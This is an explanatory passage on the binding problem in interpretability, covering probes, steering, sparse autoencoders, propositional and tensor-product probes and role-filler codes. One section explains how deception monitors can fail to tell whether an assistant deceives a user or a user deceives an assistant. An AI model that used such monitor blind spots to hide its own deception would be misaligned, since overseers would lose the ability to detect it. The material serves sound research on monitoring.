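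### Several copies of one feature

A network can record pairings by addition alone if it uses different directions for different objects. Wattenberg and Viégas write this as:

r = Ax + By

Here x and y are the feature vectors of the two objects, and A and B are fixed matrices that turn them in different directions. If x describes the square and y the circle, the two scenes become:

First scene: A(red + square) + B(blue + circle)

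Second scene: A(blue + square) + B(red + circle)

The sums A red + B blue and A blue + B red differ by (A − B)(red − blue), which is generally not zero. The pairing therefore survives in a single vector, as it does when a system multiplies features by tags.

A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably learn one entry for red in the first object and another for red in the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. The four active entries now fit only one scene. But each entry for red is active on inputs that contain something red, and if researchers label both "red", they discard the vector's information about which object is red.

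The number of entries also grows. With 1,000 features and two objects, echo features require 2,000 entries. If the network multiplies features together instead, there are up to a million combinations, and many will be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each idea may be common enough to have an entry but the combination may not.

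Attention heads act similarly to A and B, since each head copies information through its own matrices. However, these matrices may overlap and preserve only part of a vector. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open how often trained networks contain echo features.

### Whose colour does a probe report?

A linear probe for red correctly gives the same output for both summed scenes, because both contain red. A linear probe for a red square must also give the same output for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Real pooled vectors contain more than a plain sum, but a linear probe may not be able to read the extra information, as Huang and colleagues found with the class token.

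Giving the probe separate token vectors does not always solve this. Suppose that it receives the vectors for "red" and "square" side by side, and that each carries tag 1 or tag 2. The probe has to say whether the tags match. A linear probe adds a contribution from each word, which we can call r₁ or r₂ for "red" and s₁ or s₂ for "square", and compares the total with a threshold T. It needs:

Tags match: r₁ + s₁ > T and r₂ + s₂ > T

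Tags differ: r₁ + s₂ < T and r₂ + s₁ < T

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives r₁ + r₂ + s₁ + s₂ > 2T. Adding those in the second gives r₁ + r₂ + s₁ + s₂ < 2T. These can't both be true, so no linear probe can do the task, however much data it is trained on, but a probe that multiplies the two tags can.

A careless test could hide this limit. If the square comes first in every text, its tag is always 1, and a linear probe can succeed by reading only the tag on "red". The same probe would then fail on texts that mention the circle first.

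### Steering one object

Steering means adding a direction to a model's vectors while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. Adding "red" to the sum for either scene gives:

2 red + blue + square + circle

The result contains more red, but nothing assigns the extra red to the square or the circle. Nor can any steering vector exchange the colours in a plain sum. In the first scene, the square's colour has to change by blue − red and the circle's by red − blue, and these changes add up to zero.

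Because each token has its own vector, steering can be much more precise than adding "red" to every vector. Researchers could replace "blue" with "red" in one word's vector, or exchange two tags, as Feng and Steinhardt did.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe another way in which steering could go wrong. Suppose that a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous word's vector to each word's own:

new vector = t + A × (previous t)

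Suppose v is the direction for toxic content, and A is the matrix the model applies when it copies information about one word into the next word's vector. A toxic word then has v in its own vector and adds Av to the next one. Researchers who train a probe on the vector of a harmless final word would find Av, because that vector holds the evidence of toxicity in this form. The probe could predict toxic text well, but subtracting Av from every vector would remove only the record of the previous word. It would leave v, which may matter more for what the model writes next. The best direction for control would be some mixture of v and Av, which researchers would have to find by experiment.

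This example is hypothetical. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best for changing it, but note that a probe can also pick up correlations that play no part in the behaviour.

### Lists of features in language models

If active entries work like a list of properties, adding an adjective should add entries without removing any, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun alone and then adding up to five adjectives. They inserted each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which entries were active at the noun.

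The adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's entries, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In a detailed analysis of the smallest, Gemma 3 270M, up to about 60% of the lost entries in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may have already used the information or represented it in another way. The same pattern appeared with Matryoshka autoencoders, so the tendency of specific entries to displace general ones probably does not explain the loss.

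Each sentence described a single object, so these losses are not binding errors. They show that a missing entry is weak evidence that the model has lost the corresponding property. The problem is not inevitable, since wide autoencoders did behave like a list when Bolik and colleagues trained them on synthetic data.

A second finding is closer to binding. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dictionary entries in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions. In one text, one entry in a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two entries were active on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents.

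The researchers tested the pairs by steering the model towards one member of a pair while it continued a text. Another language model then judged which member's example passages the continuation resembled. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the topic that the entry had marked in that text. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

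These entries seem to work like pronouns, whose meaning depends on the text, so a fixed label such as "casino" would be wrong for the next document. The entries are unlikely to be accidents of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense entries from the last layer's vectors and trained a new autoencoder, it learned almost no dense entries. But they can't rule out that the entries represent some general property that is hard to describe, and they do not claim to have proved a binding mechanism. The entries track the current topic, which is different from matching a colour to a shape.

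### Failures on new combinations

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tests what happens when familiar features occur together for the first time. Suppose training includes features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A probe for feature 1 can rely partly on feature 2, which always accompanies it in training. When feature 1 appears with feature 3 instead, the probe may fail.

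The researchers used synthetic vectors with known feature directions and more features than dimensions. They compared sparse autoencoders and linear probes with a classical method that works out the active features for each input separately. Given the true directions, this method classified about 97% of new feature combinations correctly, even with 10,000 features. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the original vectors. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over that probe.

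Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failures of linear probes and sparse autoencoders to different causes. Squeezing many features into fewer dimensions can turn a straight boundary between two classes into a curved one, which a linear probe can't represent. Sparse autoencoders failed mainly because their dictionaries contained the wrong directions. Keeping an autoencoder's dictionary but computing the active entries separately for each input did not help much, and neither did more training data. The classical method also failed to learn a good dictionary when there were thousands of features.

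The researchers also tested Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, but only on ordinary text classification. In Gemma, average accuracy was 94.6% with a sparse autoencoder, 95.6% with a linear probe on the original vectors and 95.8% with the classical method. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so the failure on new combinations has been shown only in synthetic data.

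Better dictionaries would not solve the binding problem either. "New combination" here means features that have not been active together before, but our two scenes have the same active features.

### The case for directions

All of this is consistent with models storing pairings as directions. Feng and Steinhardt changed a model's answers by adding the difference between two tags, so the tags are directions. Li and colleagues likewise assumed that an image patch's vector is the sum of a part for its features and a part that records which other patches belong to the same object.

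Transformers pass information through linear steps, such as an attention head copying a value. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that any feature a model decodes through such a step must occupy the same linear subspace in every context. This gives a general reason to expect features to be directions and helps explain why simple probes work so often. But a model can store two tags linearly and still need a product, such as that of a query and a key, to compute whether they match.

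Reading each token's entries separately also preserves much of the information researchers lose when they merge the entries from all the tokens into one list. If a model has copied "red" into the vector for "square", the entries active at "square" directly show the square's color. If it uses tags, "red" and "square" share a tag in the first scene but not in the second.

It is less certain whether a dictionary would include entries for the tags. Wattenberg and Viégas warned that tags might be effectively random from one text to the next, which would leave a sparse autoencoder with no regular pattern to learn. Dai and colleagues later found that tags for items in a list follow a consistent order along one direction, which gives some reason for optimism. Researchers could test for such entries by checking whether any entry stays active when they change a word but keep its tag, and switches off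 when they change the tag but keep the word.

### Which claims survive

Binding is a bigger problem for the claim that representations decompose into independent features than for the claim that they are linear. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, so a tag or a whole object can have a direction too. But a tag's meaning depends on which other tokens carry it. If we know that "square" has tag 1, we still have to find the colour with tag 1 to learn the square's colour.

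| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| A token vector is largely a sum of directions | Yes, if tags and combinations count as features |
| A probe can show that a vector contains "red" | Yes, but that does not show which object is red |
| One list of features describes a whole scene or text | No, unless the entries also record the pairings |
| Separate lists for each token preserve the pairings | Often, if the lists include any tags and the reader compares them |
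| A larger dictionary will recover the pairings | Only if the vector still contains them and the combinations are common enough to learn |
| Adding a feature's direction changes the intended object | Only if the intervention also selects that object |

### Who is deceiving whom?

Safety researchers would like to detect when a model is deceiving someone. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features might help rule out dangerous behaviour. But they noted that the absence of a "deceptive behavior" feature is the wrong thing to look for, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception. They suggested the narrower claim that no deception feature takes part in certain computations.

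Because of the binding problem, a list of active features may also fail to show who is doing what to whom. Features for assistant, user and deception may be active both when an AI assistant is deceiving a user and when the user is deceiving the assistant. In the first case someone should stop the assistant, and in the second the assistant should be on its guard.

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 conversations. The assistant deceives the user in 10, someone else's deception comes up in 90, and the other 900 involve no deception. A perfect detector for the topic of deception flags 100 conversations, and 90 of them are false alarms. But if the company tests the detector only on the 10 and the 900, it appears to make no mistakes.

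Steering has a similar problem. Subtracting the deception direction from every token might make the assistant less likely to deceive, but it could also make the assistant worse at noticing that a user is lying.

More specific features help only in part. An entry for "assistant as deceiver" separates the first two situations, but not these:

| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant deceives | the auditor | the user |
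| The supplier deceives | the user | the auditor |

Suppose the assistant deceives the user and the supplier deceives the auditor. The same four role features would be active if the assistant deceived the auditor and the supplier deceived the user. The features identify the deceivers and the deceived, but not who deceived whom, just as "Mary as patient" did not show who loved Mary in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor needs either a feature for the whole relation, such as "the assistant deceives the user", or a way to detect which deceiver and victim share a binding tag.

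Developers can test for this with pairs of texts that contain the same people and acts but swap the roles, much as Treisman and Schmidt used matched displays to isolate binding errors. A monitor for deception by the assistant should give a high score when the assistant lies to the user and a low score when the user lies to the assistant. If it gives both texts the same score, it has detected deception but not who is doing the deceiving.

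## Probes that read bindings

A monitor can't determine who is deceiving whom without identifying which words in a text belong together. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces propositional probes, which read this from a model's vectors. They identify the people and attributes in a text, then use the model's own binding tags to join them into statements such as "Greg works as a nurse".

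### Finding the tags

Feng and colleagues studied the language model Tulu-2-13B using short texts about two people. Each text names both people and gives each one's country, occupation and favourite food, so it contains six facts. They trained one linear probe for names and one for each kind of attribute. The country probe, for example, reads one token vector at a time and outputs one of 16 countries or "none".

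They then needed to measure whether a name and an attribute have matching tags. A linear probe can't do this, so they looked for a score that multiplies the two vectors:

Score = xᵀHy

Here x is the vector for the name, y is the vector for the attribute, and H is a matrix that specifies which directions in x match which directions in y. The researchers could have trained H on correct pairs, but they derived it from the model's own answers instead:

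1. They took texts with two people and two countries and moved the two pairs' tags to the midpoint between them. The model could no longer tell the pairs apart, so it gave the right country a probability of about 0.5.
2. They considered a small change u, added to the first name's vector and subtracted from the second's, and a small change v, applied to the countries in the same way.
3. They calculated how the probability of the right answer depends on u and v together.

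Changing only the names shouldn't help, because both countries still have the same tag, and neither should changing only the countries. The probability rises above 0.5 only if the two changes match. In the simplest case it equals 0.5 + uᵀHv, and differentiating once with respect to u and once with respect to v gives H. Because H is a matrix of second derivatives, or a Hessian, the researchers call this a Hessian-based algorithm.

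The 50 strongest of the 5,120 directions were enough to control the pairings. In texts with three people, swapping the components of two names' vectors along these directions also swapped their countries in the model's answers, even though H came from texts with only two people. Random sets of directions could not be used to swap the pairings without also swapping the names themselves.

The finished probe scores how well a name and an attribute match, using a weighted dot product within these 50 directions. It finds every name in the text, then assigns each attribute to the name that matches it best. With three people, the score did not clearly separate the second person from the third, so the researchers tested the finished probe only on texts about two people.

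### Stories, translations and unfaithful answers

The researchers trained the probes on texts made from a fixed template. To test the probes on other texts, they had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the facts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They compared the probes' output with the probed model's answers to questions about each person.

One measure was the number of facts that appeared in both the output and the true list, divided by the number of distinct facts across the two lists. If a probe swaps the two people's countries, for example, four of its six facts are right and the lists contain eight distinct facts, so it scores 4/8, or 0.5. By this measure, the probe did about as well as the model's answers on the templates, the stories and the translations. In Spanish, it was significantly worse than the model's answers at getting all six facts right. Much of that loss may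 have come from failing to recognise foods rather than failing to bind them to people, since the food probe transferred less well.

The researchers then made the model's answers unreliable in three ways. First, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. The model's answers became less accurate, but the probe's output did not. Second, they fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly, and the probe still recovered the facts. Both results suggest that the model had paired the words correctly and went wrong only when it answered.

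In the third situation, each text stated the genders and occupations of two people, and the model was more accurate when these fitted gender stereotypes. The probe had a much weaker form of the same bias. Stereotypes therefore seem to affect both how the model pairs the words and how it uses the pairs to answer, and a probe can avoid only the second effect.

Feng and colleagues caution against using the probes to certify that a model is faithful to its input. The fine-tuning in the second experiment targeted the model's answers, but other training might change the pairings themselves.

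The probe also cannot read the relation between two words. It treats every country as the place where someone lives, so it could not distinguish "born in France" from "lives in France". Matching tags would also not be enough when both words refer to people. They might show that the assistant and the user belong to the same act of deception, but not which of them is lying. To identify the liar, a probe also has to read each person's role.

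### A probe for 64 squares

Smolensky's tensor products do record roles. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe with this structure for OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on the moves from 20 million games of Othello. The transformer's input never includes the board, but its vectors represent it. Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player whose turn it is, or holds an opponent's piece. A single vector therefore has to record which state goes with which square.

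Earlier researchers had read the board with linear probes, which use a separate direction for each combination of square and state. There are 64 × 3 = 192 combinations, and each direction has 512 numbers, so the probes need 98,304 numbers. The probes are about 99% accurate, so linear probes can read bindings when there are few enough combinations to give each its own direction. But these directions don't show what "empty" on one square has in common with "empty" on another.

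In the structured probe, each square has a role vector r and each state has a filler vector f, which all the squares share. A learned map M turns the model's vector h into a grid, and the probe then unbinds the grid with both vectors:

Score for state c on square s = rₛᵀ M(h) f꜀

| Part of the probe | Size | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Square vectors | 64 × 52 | 3,328 |
| State vectors | 3 × 2 | 6 |
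| Map from the model's vector to the grid | 52 × 2 × 512 | 53,248 |
| **Total** | | 56,582 |

This probe also reached 99% accuracy. Two numbers are enough for each state because one direction can separate empty squares from occupied ones and another can separate the two players' pieces.

Multiplying out the structured probe gives one direction for each combination of square and state. Lee and colleagues compared these directions with those of the original linear probes. When each square vector had 64 numbers, the two sets were almost identical. This is expected, because a probe of this size can store all the original directions in a different arrangement. A probe with 56 numbers per square cannot store them all, but its directions were still very similar to the originals.

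Any set of directions that resemble one another can be compressed, so the researchers also tried a standard compression method that ignores squares and states. The compressed linear probes were only 85% accurate with about as many numbers as the structured probe, and they needed about 50% more numbers to reach 99%.

A structured probe's high accuracy does not show that the representation it reads has the same structure. In a control experiment, researchers gave each combination of square and state a random vector and represented a board as the sum of 64 of these. This representation had no shared structure, yet a structured probe trained on it also reached 99% accuracy.

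The probe's arrangement of the squares is better evidence. In the probe trained on OthelloGPT, roughly 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% for the random code. The model's vectors therefore contain some of the board's geometry, beyond what the probe's design and the typical arrangement of pieces would produce.

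Lee and colleagues also used the probe to change the state of a square in the model's vectors. The moves that the model then treated as legal matched the altered board almost perfectly. But Lee and colleagues chose the strength of each change separately for each board, and the original linear directions worked about as well. The experiment shows that the model uses the information about the square, but it doesn't show that the model stores this information as a product, and the paper doesn't claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products.

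### One code behind several methods

A probe starts with a vector and recovers what it represents. Zhang and McCoy worked in the opposite direction, building a vector from words and their roles:

vector ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃) + b

The fillers are the subject, verb and object of sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef", which are built from 77 occupations and five verbs. W is a learned matrix and b is a learned offset. This role-filler code explained 90% to 94% of the variation in the vectors of three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. It explained 64% to 74% of the variation in the vector for the full stop in three language models.

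Several standard interpretability methods follow from the code by algebra. Suppose two sentences differ only in their subject. Everything else cancels when we subtract one vector from the other:

(the actor will see the chef) − (the doctor will see the chef) = W((actor − doctor) ⊗ subject)

The difference doesn't depend on the verb or the object, so it should be the same in "the actor will help the pilot" and "the doctor will help the pilot". This explains why researchers can solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. Zhang and McCoy similarly derived three other methods and compared each with its usual form.

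| Method | How the code produces it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | difference between two words in the same role | as accurate as the usual method, or more so |
| Linear probes | unbinding a role | for the subject, 90% against 99% in one embedding model, and 100% for both in another |
| Sparse autoencoders | one entry for each word in each role | explained 92% to 99% of the variation, against 96% to almost 100% |
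| Activation patching | replacing one word with another in the same role | correlation above 0.999 with the usual method's effects |

The autoencoder builds its entries for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" from the same vector for "linguist", whereas a standard dictionary would list them as two unrelated features.

The four methods all follow from the same equation, so their successes are not independent confirmations. The patching result is also less surprising than it looks, because Zhang and McCoy started from the model's own vector and changed only the part that the code predicted would differ. Anything the code failed to explain stayed in place, so the patched model could work well even if the code was incomplete.

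### Moving an adjective

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested a similar code on a wider range of tasks. They gave problems in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. They then replaced the model's vectors for each problem, in every layer, with vectors built from words and roles. Accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any of the six tasks.

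The code also let them move a word from one role to another. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could make the lawyer clever by changing the vectors as follows:

new vector = old vector − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

The model should then respond as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective between subject and object produced the expected answer 98% of the time. The average for 31 kinds of change across the six tasks was 90%.

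McCoy and colleagues also had to change the vectors for later words, because those vectors contain information about earlier words. When they changed only the word's own vector, they could still replace the word with a different one almost as reliably, but they succeeded much less often at moving it to another role. Information about structure therefore seems to spread further through the text than information about which words it contains.

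Moving an adjective also changes its place in the word order, so the edits might have worked by position alone. To test this, the researchers used pairs of sentences such as these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth position to eighth. The librarian is the object in the first sentence and part of a phrase describing the tutor in the second. The edit for one sentence almost never worked on the other, so position alone doesn't explain the effect. But with clauses such as "who the professor stops", the wrong edit worked in up to 61% of cases, so position explains part of the effect there.

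### Pairs left out of training

A role-filler code could fit a model's vectors without capturing any shared structure. If the code's vectors are large enough, it can learn a separate direction for each pair, such as "scientist as subject" or "scientist as object", much like a set of conjunction cells.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of the code's training. For example, the code might be trained on sentences that contain "scientist" only as the object, then have to build vectors for sentences in which "scientist" is the subject. It can do this only if the model represents "scientist" and "subject" consistently across pairs. If every pair had its own unrelated direction, the code could not learn the missing pair's direction from the training sentences.

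The researchers compared the results with the best possible guess from a code that records the words but not their roles. Three words in unfamiliar roles can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so that guess would be right one time in six. The codes clearly beat this baseline for almost every model. The exceptions were GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic and a small transformer trained to interleave letters. The method also failed, as it should, on networks that the researchers had designed to represent each pair separately.

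Zhang and McCoy found something similar in the three embedding models, where their code explained 95% of the variation for sentences with unfamiliar pairs and 97% for other sentences. Together, these results are strong evidence that the models do not use a separate direction for every pair.

These results don't show that the language models themselves can handle new combinations. The researchers left the pairs out only when they trained the code, and the language models had probably been trained on many sentences about scientists doing things. McCoy and colleagues point out that neural networks often fail on words in unfamiliar roles, and suggest that a network may develop consistent representations only for combinations it has already encountered.

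### What a good fit leaves open

In all these studies, the researchers chose the roles. A poor choice can fit the model badly, which gives some protection against seeing structure that isn't there. When McCoy and colleagues studied small networks that reverse lists of letters, numbering the letters from the left gave a poor fit, while numbering them from both ends gave an almost perfect one. But a code with more detailed roles than the model uses can fit just as well, because the extra detail can go unused. Someone monitoring ordinary conversations also would not know in advance which roles to look for.

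Fixed templates make roles harder to identify. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word, so a vector for "subject" could equally be a vector for "second word". When McCoy and colleagues used more varied sentences, numbered positions fitted the vectors for full stops much better than grammatical roles did. A small vocabulary can also limit a probe. Feng and colleagues' name probe recognises only 60 first names, so it would miss a person with any other name.

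A good fit also doesn't always show whether the model multiplies a filler by a role or adds a tag to it. Suppose we append a 1 to both the filler's vector f and the role's vector r. Their tensor product then contains f and r as well as all the products of their entries, and the matrix W can keep only f + r. The code would therefore fit a word's vector perfectly even if the model had only added a tag. A full stop's vector is more informative, because it has to record several pairs at once, and a sum of words and tags would lose the pairings.

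The code can be more accurate than the model it describes. McCoy and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS-20b's vectors for full stops. The network reconstructed 71% of sentences correctly from the vectors in a middle layer, but 96% from the code's version of the same vectors. They conclude that the model follows the code only approximately. This would be a drawback for a monitor, because the code could show the correct pairing in a sentence where the model had confused it.

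A related problem is that a powerful probe may work out the binding itself. Suppose a probe receives the vectors for every word in "a red square and a blue circle", including their positions. It could learn that a colour belongs to the noun after it and pair the words correctly even if the model had never done so. Feng and colleagues' method is less open to this objection because they derived the matching score from changes in the model's answers and showed that the same directions control its pairings.

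Researchers could run a similar check on any probe by swapping two tags inside the model without changing the text. A probe that reads the model's bindings should then output the swapped pairs, while one that infers the pairs from word order should output the original ones. A probe that relied only on tags would still miss direct bindings, even if it passed this check.
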